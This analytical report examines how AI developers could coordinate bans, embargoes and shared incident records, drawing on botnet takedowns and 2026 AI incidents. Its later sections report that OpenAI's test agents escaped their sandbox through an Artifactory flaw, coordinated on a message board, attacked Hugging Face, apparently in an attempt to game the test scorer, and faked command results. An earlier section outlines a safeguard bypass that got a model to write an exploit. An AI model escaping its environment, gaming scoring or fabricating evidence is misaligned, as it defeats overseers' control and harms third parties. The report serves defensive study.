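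Athena's work seems closest to the deduplication that CISA describes, since organising findings includes deciding which belong together and who should deal with them. An industry coalition can build on the relationships that software companies and maintainers already have. Gold Eagle can add the government's knowledge of what foreign spies and criminal groups are targeting. Lorenc, whose company created Athena, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. He hopes the different efforts will work together.

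Lightwell is a clearinghouse that also pays for repairs, and IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to it. Since June, it has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software libraries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (2026). When a customer of its premium service reports a flaw, Red Hat assesses it, writes a patch for the version the customer uses and coordinates the repair with the project's maintainers. The number comes from Red Hat and doesn't show how serious the flaws were. Still, outsiders can compare it with later results, and Gold Eagle has yet to provide a result they can use this way.

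Paying customers may have different priorities from everyone else. Lightwell's early adopters include Bank of America, JPMorganChase and Visa, so software that large banks use is likely to get attention first. A small library that hospitals depend on might have to wait for a government programme or a volunteer.

When there are several clearinghouses, they also have to catch duplicates between them. If A reports the image library's flaw to Gold Eagle, B to Athena and C to Akrites, the flaw could get three case numbers and three leads. Lorenc expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw. The clearinghouses would also need to record one another's case numbers and check whether a flaw already has a lead before assigning their own.

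## When does one organisation's defence harm another's?

Agreeing on who investigates a case doesn't settle when each company may act on it. In the invented warning, Developer A asked Developers B and C to take no visible action until 21 October. Outside AI, defenders have interfered with each other's work for years, sometimes while acting under a court order. The best-documented cases involve botnets and processor flaws. In June 2026, a government order had a similar effect on two AI models.

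### Bans that warn the attacker

A banned user finds out at once and can respond quickly, as the virologists' platform and the Alibaba-linked operators did. A second company monitoring either group would have seen the group's accounts go quiet or be used differently, and would not have known why.

A developer that bans a harmful user may think the ban has succeeded even if the user has only moved to another developer. Suppose an actor sends Developer A 90 harmful requests a day and, after being banned, sends 80 a day to Developer B instead. A no longer receives any of these requests, but the total has fallen by only 11%. B sees a new user with no history and has no reason to be suspicious unless A warns it.

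A published report can also warn the actor it describes. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020) note that if someone publishes a flaw in malware, whoever wrote it will probably repair it. Publishing how a developer recognised an operation has the same drawback. Now that Anthropic has published the Kenyan operator's habit of ordering posts in batches of 50, anyone running a similar campaign can pick a different number. Publication can help developers too, as when OpenAI recognised the A2Z actor from a public report. A developer can get most of the benefits of both secrecy and publication by sharing such details privately with other developers first, then publishing them once nobody needs them to find the operation's accounts.

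No AI developer appears to have published a case in which another company's ban ruined its investigation. Such conflicts may be rare, or the affected developers may never have learned why their investigations failed.

### Citadel, 2013

A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. The computers regularly contact certain domain names for instructions. A defender who gains control of one of these domains can point it at their own server, known as a sinkhole, and see which computers contact it. In February 2013, for example, Poland's incident response team and its parent organisation took over three domains of a botnet built with the Citadel malware. According to CERT Polska's *Citadel plitfi botnet report* (2013), 11,730 different machines contacted the sinkhole. Defenders use such records to tell network owners which of their computers are infected.

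In early June 2013, Microsoft worked with the FBI and financial companies to disrupt more than 1,400 Citadel botnets. It seized over 4,000 domains and pointed them at its own server. The Register's *Microsoft borks botnet takedown in Citadel snafu* (2013) reports that security researchers already controlled nearly 1,000 of those domains. More than 300 belonged to abuse.ch, a Swiss project that passed its data to the Shadowserver Foundation, a volunteer group that warns network owners about infections.

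Shadowserver could no longer warn the owners of several thousand infected computers, according to the researcher quoted in iTnews' *Microsoft defends sinkholing Citadel*. The loss also made infection statistics misleading. Jisc, which runs the network for British universities, told its members in *citadel* (2013) that they might see fewer reported infections in the coming weeks because of the lost sinkholes. A university that missed the notice could have thought that infections had actually fallen.

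Microsoft had a much larger figure in its favour, an estimate that it had freed more than 1.2 million computers from the criminals' control (eWeek, *Microsoft Liberates More Than 1.2 Million PCs From Citadel Botnet*). The computers were still infected, but Microsoft planned to work with internet providers and response teams to clean them. The new sinkhole may therefore have replaced some of the data that the researchers lost.

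Even so, Microsoft could have disrupted Citadel just as much without taking the researchers' domains, because criminals could no longer use them. Something similar had happened when Microsoft seized domains of the ZeuS botnet in 2012, and abuse.ch had since set up a private registry of sinkholes that law enforcement and security organisations could consult. A registry helps only if organisations planning takedowns check it and leave the listed sinkholes alone.

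The operation also seems to have missed many of the criminals' servers. Sophos, a security company, checked 72 of them and found that more than half were not on Microsoft's list, and another 20% were on the list but still untouched (TimW, 2013, *Microsofts botnet take down criticised*). The sample is small, but a takedown that leaves so many servers running warns their operators and gives them time to move.

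### No-IP, 2014

A year later, Microsoft's action also hit ordinary customers. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft took over 22 domains belonging to No-IP to stop two families of malware. No-IP is a dynamic DNS provider, which gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing. Its service suits both people who run a game server or a camera at home and criminals who want to move their control servers often.

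After Microsoft seized 22 No-IP domains to disrupt malware, No-IP said that Microsoft's servers could not handle its customers' billions of queries and that millions of innocent users had lost service. Microsoft listed just over 20,000 malicious hosts, so even if "millions" meant only two million, the seizure cut off about a hundred innocent users for each malicious host. The claim of millions comes from a company that Microsoft was suing, but Securelist's *Microsoft seizes 22 NO-IP domains, disrupts cybercriminal and nation state APT malware* reports that the security company Kaspersky also heard from many people whose clean hosts had stopped working.

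Kaspersky lost two sinkholes that it had been using to notify victims of espionage in many countries. It still called the seizure a major blow to attackers, because at least a quarter of the advanced hacking groups it tracked had been affected. It also expected those groups to rely more on hacked websites and direct internet addresses, which would make them harder to cut off in one action. By 4 July, No-IP had its domains back.

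An AI developer's defence can harm a vendor when criminals and honest customers reach a model through the same vendor's access keys. If the developer cancels stolen keys without warning the vendor, it stops the thieves but also shuts down whatever the vendor's customers were running. A warning would let the vendor switch to new keys before the old ones are cancelled.

### Fixes that reveal a flaw

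When a software company publishes a patch for its own product, it can expose other companies' products, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, find the flaw and look for it in similar products. FIRST therefore advises companies to agree on an embargo while everyone affected prepares a fix, unless there is clear evidence that the flaw is already public or that attackers are using it.

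The embargo on Spectre and Meltdown shows how hard it is to keep a flaw secret when many participants know about it. These flaws let a program read memory that the processor should have kept from it, and they affected most computers in use. Google's researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed an unusually urgent change to the way Linux separates memory. On 26 December, an AMD engineer explained on a public mailing list why AMD's processors didn't need the change. The explanation was reasonable, but it gave outsiders a strong hint about the flaw. After press reports in early January, Google and the others published on 3 January, six days early.

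Large companies that had known for months released patches within hours or days. Smaller cloud providers and some operating system teams had to start from the public reports, as did US cybersecurity officials, whom Intel hadn't told. Several early patches caused problems. Microsoft paused an update that stopped some AMD computers from starting, and Intel told customers to stop installing one of its fixes because it made computers restart. It's hard to know how much of this came from the lost six days, since Intel had already had seven months.

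A fix can also do harm when its author doesn't tell anyone what it repairs. In June 2015 the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, fixed a fault that nobody recognised as a security flaw until May 2016. Companies that had installed the complete update were safe, but those that copied only the identified security fixes into their products remained vulnerable for another eleven months, according to FIRST.

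Including more companies in an embargo protects more users but makes a leak more likely. If each participant has a 1% chance of leaking, independently of the others, an embargo with 20 participants has about an 18% chance of leaking, and one with 100 has about a 63% chance. FIRST suggests that sharing communities could expel members who leak. When secrecy is difficult, a company can publish only the name of the affected product, the worst possible effect and the date of the fix. OpenSSL did this in April 2016, giving its users five days to prepare.

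Embargoes on safeguard bypasses can usually be shorter than those on software vulnerabilities, because a developer can change a hosted model for all its users at once, without waiting for customers to install anything. Attackers see that a prompt has stopped working, but they can't compare the old and new code. Suppose the same bypass works on models from companies A, B and C, which need two, five and nine days respectively to repair their safeguards. A can deploy its fix on the second day and keep the explanation private until the ninth. If A describes the method in a blog post on day two, attackers have a week to use it against C.

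This arrangement does not work for open-weight models. The developer can release a safer version, but people can keep copies of the old one that they have already downloaded, so an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end. The companies would have to set a date by which the hosted models should be protected and accept that the bypass will keep working on the old copies.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

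A government's defensive action can also disrupt other defenders, as happened in June 2026 when the US government responded to the bypass that Amazon had found. The government and Anthropic have described that bypass very differently.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5, its most advanced model, and Fable 5, a version for the general public with extra safeguards. On 12 June, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls for such a purpose.

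The government's side comes mainly from White House adviser David Sacks. He wrote that officials acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026). The risk analysis company RANE says in *U.S. Anthropic export controls chill U.S. AI industry* (2026) that Amazon's report reportedly showed a way to reach Mythos 5 that threatened national security, and that the White House was worried about China's access.

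Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the bypass was to ask Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. A demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were grounds for recalling a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

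Later information supports parts of both accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that Amazon's researchers got Fable to identify vulnerabilities and, in one case, to provide an exploit, which is code that attacks a flaw. Providing an exploit is more serious than finding known flaws, and Anthropic later trained a new classifier. But Anthropic maintained that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing which flaw the exploit was for and how well weaker models did on the same test.

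The effects of the order are clearer. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* that Anthropic had limited Mythos to key partners who were using it to secure critical software. These partners lost access too, although a weakness in Fable's safeguards had no obvious bearing on their work with Mythos. The Commerce Department let selected organisations regain access to Mythos in the last week of June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, told Reuters that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

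Withdrawing Fable also left Anthropic with no new traffic in which to spot other people trying the bypass. It could still search the three days of records from before the shutdown, because it kept customers' Fable data for 30 days to study such attempts. If the danger was as serious as officials believed, the withdrawal was well worth the loss of later traffic. But if Anthropic was right that other models could give the same help, anyone who wanted it could still get it from one of them.

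Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls the episode a "pickup game" in which government and industry made up the rules as they went, without agreed facts. Even the 90 minutes' notice that a source at Anthropic described isn't much use to a developer that doesn't know what it is supposed to fix.

### When is it worth waiting?

Suppose Developer A has found one account of a criminal network and hopes to find the rest. It can ban the account today, or watch it for a few days and then remove the whole network. Let p be the chance of mapping the network, V the value of doing so, h the harm that the account does each day and d the number of days. Waiting pays if:

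p × V > h × d

V and h must be in the same unit, such as the number of people defrauded. If A has a 40% chance of mapping the network in four days, and that would save 100 people from fraud, the expected value of waiting is 0.4 × 100 = 40 people.

| Daily harm (h) | Harm over four days | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 | Wait |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | No difference |
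| 15 | 60 | 40 | Ban now |

A should review its decision every day during the four days. If the chance of success is the same each day, it has to be about 12% a day for the total chance to reach 40% by the fourth day. Waiting one more day is then worth 12 people, and A should ban the account as soon as the daily harm rises above that. This limit is slightly higher than the 10 in the table because A can stop waiting as soon as it succeeds.

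Bans by other companies can reduce the value of waiting. Suppose B and C each have a 25% chance of banning the same actor during the four days, and a ban by either would ruin A's investigation. The chance that neither acts is 0.75², or about 56%, so A's chance of mapping the network falls from 40% to 22.5%. Waiting is now worth 22.5, so it benefits A only if the daily harm is below about 5.6. If B and C agree to hold off, the limit returns to 10.

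The formula also holds only if a ban stops the harm. If the actor would cause half of it anyway with another company's model, a ban prevents only 30 of the 60 in the last row of the table, and waiting becomes the better choice. Investigators should be careful with this argument, because it can justify leaving almost any account open, and the people who estimate p and V often want to continue the investigation. If V is really 50, half the original estimate, waiting is worth only 20, and even at a daily harm of 5 there is nothing to gain by waiting.

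### Who pays for the delay?

The people harmed in those four days are usually not the people the investigation later protects. If a developer had watched the dating-app studio for another week to identify its owners, some of the people receiving its messages might have lost money, without being consulted, so that future victims would not. The developer loses no money by waiting and gets a better threat report, so it has a reason to wait too long.

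The harm can also fall unevenly between companies. If A wants to watch an actor who is attacking B's customers, those customers suffer the harm while A investigates. B should therefore have a strong say in how long A waits before acting.

A developer can often reduce the harm while it waits. It can warn likely victims, or quietly block the most dangerous requests and allow the rest. In the last row of the table, cutting the daily harm from 15 to 6 would reduce the total harm from waiting to 24, below the expected value of 40. But a sudden change in what the model refuses may alert the actor almost as clearly as a ban, and warned victims may confront the person who was deceiving them.

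A developer that has good reason to think a user is about to kill somebody should not weigh that death against the value of mapping a network. It may be unsure whether the threat is real, as OpenAI's staff were when they reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account, but watching quietly is a poor way to find out when the police could check on the person.

### A deconfliction procedure

AI developers could handle most of these conflicts with a short routine. Suppose Developer B decides on 13 October to ban the account that Developer A warned it about.

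1. **Notice of intent.** B tells A and C which case it means, what it plans to do, when, and what the user will notice. The case number is enough to identify the user, so B doesn't have to send anyone new personal data.
2. **Objection window.** A and C have four hours to object. An objection has to say what the ban would ruin, how many more days the investigation needs and who is at risk in the meantime. If nobody answers, B may go ahead.
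3. **Named lead.** The company leading the case compares the objection with the expected harm and proposes a time. Each company still makes the final decision about its own accounts.
4. **Simultaneous action.** All three save their records, then ban the user's accounts within the same hour. If B acted in the morning and C in the evening, the user would have a day to empty the account at C.
5. **Exception for imminent harm.** If B expects serious harm before the window closes, it acts at once, tells the others within an hour and explains why it couldn't wait.

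FIRST recommends a single lead when several coordinators are involved, and wants all parties to share their plans and agree on timelines. But its guidelines cover software flaws and do not set a period for objections. Parties handling a flaw under embargo already have a date to work towards, whereas a company that plans to ban an account may not know that anyone else is interested in it.

Security organisations have acted simultaneously on a large scale. In February 2026, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft, Europol and police forces seized 330 domains that supported Tycoon 2FA, a service that helped criminals bypass two-step logins. Microsoft's summary mentions no damage to other defenders, although the company would have little reason to publicise any.

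### Does coordination slow urgent defence?

The obvious objection is that attackers won't wait for the window to close. The criminals who attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days averaged seven or eight a day. If the first target had needed everyone's consent before acting, a one-day window would have taken away much of the time the others had to prepare.

But the procedure only needs to delay actions the attacker can see. The first target could have warned the other companies immediately, and each could have closed the same hole in its own systems without asking anyone. A company under attack should also be free to remove the attacker from its own network. The window makes most sense before a ban or public report, when the actor isn't about to do serious damage.

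Even then, a window for every ban would probably do more harm than good. Suppose 5% of planned bans would ruin another company's investigation, and each of those investigations is worth 20, the net gain from waiting in the first row of the table. Avoiding these conflicts is then worth an average of one unit per ban. At a daily harm of 5, a one-day window would allow five units of harm, far more than the benefit, while a four-hour window would allow about 0.8, only slightly less than the benefit.

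Checking automatically first would help much more. OpenAI, which acts against thousands of accounts a week over distillation alone, could hardly send its competitors a written notice for each one. Instead, each company could keep a private list of the accounts it is investigating, and software could compare a planned ban with the others' lists, using the encrypted matching described earlier. If there is no match, the ban goes ahead within seconds. Only the remaining 5% of bans would need a person and a four-hour window. As with the Citadel sinkholes, the lists are useful only if the companies check them before they act.

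The exception for imminent harm is easy to abuse, because almost any threat can look urgent to the team handling it. Requiring a company to explain itself afterwards lets the others see whether it keeps calling ordinary cases emergencies. The same rule would have been useful in June 2026, when officials believed the danger couldn't wait. They may have been right, but a written technical explanation within a day would have let Anthropic either fix the bypass sooner or show them why they were mistaken.

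## How should shared situation awareness be structured?

Companies need to know something about what the others are seeing and planning so that they don't disrupt one another's work. Researchers have studied this kind of situation awareness in pilots, soldiers and emergency crews, but disagree about whether a team needs one picture that everybody holds or several that fit together. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a useful case for weighing the two views, because the victim and the developer whose models attacked it each had part of the evidence for days before they compared it.

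### Noticing, understanding and predicting

Mica Endsley published the best-known theory of situation awareness in 1995. Its three levels are perception (noticing the relevant facts), comprehension (understanding them) and projection (predicting what will probably happen next). For example, an analyst might notice a computer contacting many others on its network, recognise that an AI model under test is looking for a way out, and expect it to try the internet next.

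Better data can correct failures of perception, but it may not help an analyst who has the facts but misreads them. In 1996, Debra Jones and Endsley studied aviation incident reports and attributed about three-quarters of the errors in situation awareness to perception.

Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share models and datasets, had more trouble with comprehension. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, but these were not combined into one picture at the time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attackers had also encrypted much of their traffic, so a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the encryption key.

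Other companies' safeguards made the analysis harder. Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to commercial AI models, which blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

### One picture or several?

Endsley argued that team members need the same understanding only of the facts that more than one of them uses. She calls this common understanding shared situation awareness. For example, two pilots must agree on their altitude, but the cabin crew can work without knowing it.

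In 2006, Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a different theory, distributed situation awareness, which treats awareness as a property of a whole system of people and tools. Each person holds the part that their task requires and passes information on when somebody else needs it. Two people may understand the same fact differently because they have different goals, but this does no harm as long as their views are compatible.

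Endsley replied in 2015 that her theory had never required everyone to know everything. She also objected that only people can be aware of something, while a screen or database just holds information. To explain a failure, Endsley would look for a person who lacked something they needed to know, while Stanton and Salmon would look for a failed exchange between people or tools.

Rival companies have good reasons to avoid a complete common picture. Each would see the others' users, unreleased models and weaknesses, and would have no use for most of this information. Under the distributed approach, a developer keeps its own data and passes on only what another company needs, but it often can't tell what that is. For example, Hugging Face may not recognize a server name that OpenAI's staff use every day. The companies therefore need at least a small shared picture of which cases are open and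 whom to ask.

Emergency services have long tried to build a "common operating picture", usually a map or display that every agency can see. Jeroen Wolbers and Kees Boersma observed disaster exercises in the Netherlands and reported in 2013 that professionals attached different meanings to information that looked the same. If one AI company says an incident is "contained", meaning that it has banned the accounts, another could easily think the model is no longer running.

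People who see the same information may still not discuss the parts that matter. Prashanth Rajivan and Nancy Cooke tested this in a 2018 study of simulated cyber defence, in which 30 teams of three had to find connections between security incidents. Most of the team knew about some incidents, while only one member knew about others. The teams were three times as likely to discuss the incidents that most members knew about, and without special tools they were poor at connecting the incidents that only one member knew about. Displays that showed the connections reduced the problem.

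The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may differ among professional analysts. Analysts at rival companies might well do worse, since they also have commercial and legal reasons to withhold what only they know. Regular meetings would then mostly cover cases everyone has read about. Software that compares the companies' records could find connections nobody thinks to mention.

### The attack on Hugging Face

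In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw. The models ran as agents, which can carry out commands on a computer, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. They were supposed to have no internet access, and could only install software packages through a server running a program called Artifactory.

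The agents found flaws in Artifactory that let them reach the internet, and they also used Artifactory as a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI.

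The agents uploaded datasets that made Hugging Face's servers reveal passwords and later run commands. According to a technical report by OpenAI, they went from running code in one place to having administrator access across several clusters of servers in under 13 hours. The timeline below combines that report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and later reconstruction.

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
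|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Not yet under attack | Links a network scan to test agents that are using Artifactory as a message board, and lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Not yet under attack | Finds that someone has taken over Artifactory, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
| 8–10 July | Does not know that agents are collecting its users' passwords | Does not detect that agents have reached the internet again |
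| 11–13 July | Detects the intrusion and cuts off the attackers | Does not know about the attack |
| 16 July | Announces an attack by AI agents, without knowing which model they used | Learns of the attack from the announcement |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | Does not know the source | Receives an alert about its own research network and begins stopping the tests |
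| 20 July | Tells OpenAI that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, contacts Hugging Face and recognises the connection |
| 21 July | Publicly says it sees no malicious intent | Announces that its models were responsible |

The two companies' dates mostly agree. One exception is their first contact. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July, based on a talk by OpenAI, but the later report gives 17 July.

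Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. The staff on call in June also knew about the board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of its existence and significance. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. Endsley's theory explains this part of the case well, because the people who needed the same fact did not all have it.

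An exchange between companies could have helped as early as 10 July, when an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' access tokens in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The first malicious dataset reached Hugging Face about 19 hours later. If OpenAI had been reading the board, it could have warned Hugging Face in time to cancel the tokens. This might only have delayed the attack, since agents had found six other exposed tokens in May.

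The companies missed another chance when OpenAI got in touch on 17 July. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and a storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face's public announcement included neither, and OpenAI was asking only about its own data. Stanton and Salmon's theory fits this failure better, because Hugging Face had a name that OpenAI could recognise, but neither company mentioned it.

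It isn't clear whether Hugging Face had already found the server name by 17 July. If it had, the two companies could have recognised the connection three days sooner. The attack on Hugging Face was over by then, but on 19 July agents broke further into OpenAI's own network and read 956 stored secrets. An earlier answer from Hugging Face could therefore have helped OpenAI more than Hugging Face itself.

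Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection, so most of the delay came from not knowing, rather than from keeping quiet as the headline suggests.

Other companies had even less information. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted that neither company had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Without a date, another platform would have had to search weeks of logs for similar activity. On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was notifying the services' owners directly.

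### Why the accounts differed

Hugging Face and OpenAI at first described the same attack differently. OpenAI reported stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said the attackers had entered through a malicious dataset. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* called this a "materially different attack path". Later reports show that both accounts were right. The agents used exposed credentials to upload the datasets, which then gave them further credentials.

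The companies also counted different things. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and wrote about "the agent" in the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). OpenAI's records showed that hundreds of agents took part. To Hugging Face, traffic from many agents passing through the same outside server could easily have looked like the work of one.

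The accounts still differ on at least one time. On 9 July, the agents took over a program that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud computing company, and later used it to launch the attack. noze, summarising Hugging Face's report, says the agents were running commands there with full control from 04:01. OpenAI lists the first confirmed full control at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The word "confirmed" may explain the gap. Both times should stay on record until somebody has checked, because a company that searched its logs only from the later time might miss the start.

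The most important disagreement is about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. These agents had already worked out how to produce the codes that were supposed to prove success, but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

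The agents' goal affects where a defender should expect the next attack. If they are looking for solutions, the sites that store solutions need protection. If they are trying to understand the scorer, they may also break into sites that store records of earlier tests. Until their goal is known, platforms that host such records should treat them as a possible target too.

The reports also rely on some of the same evidence. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction and supplied the messages and transcripts for the investigation by METR and Redwood. Wijk and colleagues could ask for more data but couldn't collect it themselves from OpenAI's systems, and they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably. OpenAI did not pay them, and their different conclusion about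 the motive suggests that they did more than repeat OpenAI's explanation.

### When two reports are really one

A company that receives the same claim twice may become much more confident in it than it should. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a certain group is behind a campaign. The analyst then receives a report blaming the group, and judges that such a report is four times as likely if the group is responsible as if it isn't (a likelihood ratio of 4).

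To update the estimate, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4 and gets 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4 / (4 + 9), or about 31%. If a second report is equally strong and based on independent evidence, the odds become 16 to 9 and the probability rises to 64%.

If the second report merely repeats the first, the probability is still 31%. An analyst who counts it as new evidence will believe that the group is probably responsible when it probably isn't. If six companies pass on the same report and the analyst treats them as six independent sources, the odds become 4,096 to 9 and the probability appears to be 99.8%.

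Many reports fall in between. The second company may have read the first report and also found a little evidence of its own. If that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds rise from 4:9 to 6:9, and the probability rises from 31% to 40%.

A company can even mistake its own claim for independent confirmation, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting. This can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, Developer A privately tells Developer B that it suspects the group. B mentions the suspicion in a public report without saying where it came from, and a security company cites B. A then reads the security company's article, takes it as independent support, and becomes more confident.

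The claim about stolen test solutions shows how hard it can be to count independent sources. OpenAI published it on 21 July and Hugging Face repeated it on 27 July. Hugging Face had evidence of its own, because the agents had opened five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the test and a related one. But it had also read OpenAI's explanation and received OpenAI's help, so its report added evidence without being an independent confirmation. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face changed its description of the datasets on 30 July to claim only apparent connections.

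The match on 20 July was much stronger. OpenAI found the credentials in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after independently discovering that an attacker had taken them.

Every assessment should list the original observations it depends on, so that analysts don't count the same evidence twice. If each observation has a number, software can warn an analyst when two assessments depend on the same observation. Companies only need to share the number for this, so they can keep the observation itself confidential.

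### Breaches in tests by a shared contractor

Weeks apart, Meta and Google each disclosed a breach in tests involving Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking skills. Dubach notes that OpenAI said that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

A contractor that runs tests for several developers can notice a shared problem before any of them can. If a fault in its test setup lets one developer's model reach real systems, the same fault may affect the others. Each developer knows only about its own tests, and the contractor may have promised to keep those tests confidential. A short notice that doesn't name the affected developer would let the others pause similar tests while they check for the fault.

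The company that disclosed later may have known about the problem just as early and spent the time investigating, or the two breaches may have had different causes. Either way, developers shouldn't have to wait for a finished public report to learn that a contractor they share has had a breach.

Such incidents are common enough to justify a shared list. METR has recorded 44 cases in which a large AI company's agents escaped from a test, made up results or did something their users hadn't wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

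### Four separate records

In these cases, Hugging Face had a server name that only OpenAI could recognise, and for a time each company was investigating without knowing that the other was too. The investigators still disagree about the motive. OpenAI also asked for credentials to be replaced after Hugging Face had already replaced them. Four separate records of observations, open cases, assessments and actions would cover these problems.

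| Record | Who writes it | Who reads it | How often it changes | When entries expire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | The company that saw the trace | Companies that could recognise it or search for it | As soon as someone finds something | Network addresses after 14 days, other traces after 90, unless renewed |
| Open cases | The lead for each case | Every participant | Each working day | The lead's claim after three working days without progress, the entry 90 days after the case closes |
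| Assessments | The lead, with dissents from anyone in the case | Companies working on the case | When the evidence changes, and at least weekly | After 30 days, unless the lead reviews them |
| Actions | The company that plans or takes the action | Companies it could affect | Before a visible action, and within an hour afterwards | Plans a day after their planned time, completed actions 90 days after the case closes |

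The time limits are starting points that the companies would have to adjust with experience. Expired entries should leave the working view but stay in an archive, since an old observation can still help connect two cases. Entries containing personal data may need an earlier deletion date.

Here is how the records might have looked on the evening of 20 July. The case number and percentages are invented.

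| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | 1: Hugging Face saw OpenAI's Artifactory server name in its investigation. 2: OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside storage account. 3: Hugging Face had seen the same account. |
| Open case | Case 71: AI agents broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July. Lead: Hugging Face. OpenAI is searching its test records. |
| Assessments | OpenAI's test agents carried out the attack: 95%, based on observations 1 to 3. They wanted the test solutions: 60%. No dissent yet. |
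| Actions | Hugging Face has replaced two credentials. OpenAI is stopping the tests and will save the files in the storage account before removing them. |

In August, METR and Redwood could have added their dissent about the motive without changing anything else. Hugging Face could have made its 30 July correction just as easily. It had learned that an unknown third party, not the makers of the test, had set up the program the agents took over at Modal, but the account of the commands the agents ran there stayed the same.

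Observations need a note of their source and whether the attacker could have altered them. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained commands or results that agents had faked. The fakes they noticed were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more careful attacker could leave false evidence for two companies to find, so that their separate observations would both come from the same deception.

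The list of open cases is the part that everyone should share, so it should contain little sensitive information. An entry such as "AI agents attacked a dataset platform on 11–13 July, model unknown" reveals no customer data or trade secrets, but it would have given every developer a reason to check whether its own agents had contacted such a platform on those dates. Developers are used to looking for harmful customers, and after July 2026 they should also check their own tests.

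Shared assessments should record disagreements between companies. If one company is 90% sure of an explanation and another only 30%, an average of 60% represents neither view and leaves out the reason for the difference. The second company may know something the first has missed. A company that dissents should state which observation or assumption it disputes and what evidence would settle the question.

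The record of actions supports deconfliction, but it should have fewer readers than the list of cases. A company that hosts one of the attackers' accounts needs to know when another company plans to remove the attackers' files, but a company with no connection to the case doesn't. Each additional reader increases the chance that the attackers will find out.

### What the records can't fix

OpenAI's staff knew enough in June to see that agents were misusing Artifactory, and they decided the test could continue. A shared record would not have changed that decision unless OpenAI had told somebody outside the company, which it had no obvious reason to do. The companies could agree on events that always require an entry, such as a model escaping its test environment or using another organisation's credentials.

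Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to warn Hugging Face as early as 26 May, when its agents used exposed tokens to create a data repository and a web relay there. That was more than six weeks before the attack. But such a rule applies only to what a company notices, and it isn't clear that OpenAI noticed the tokens then.

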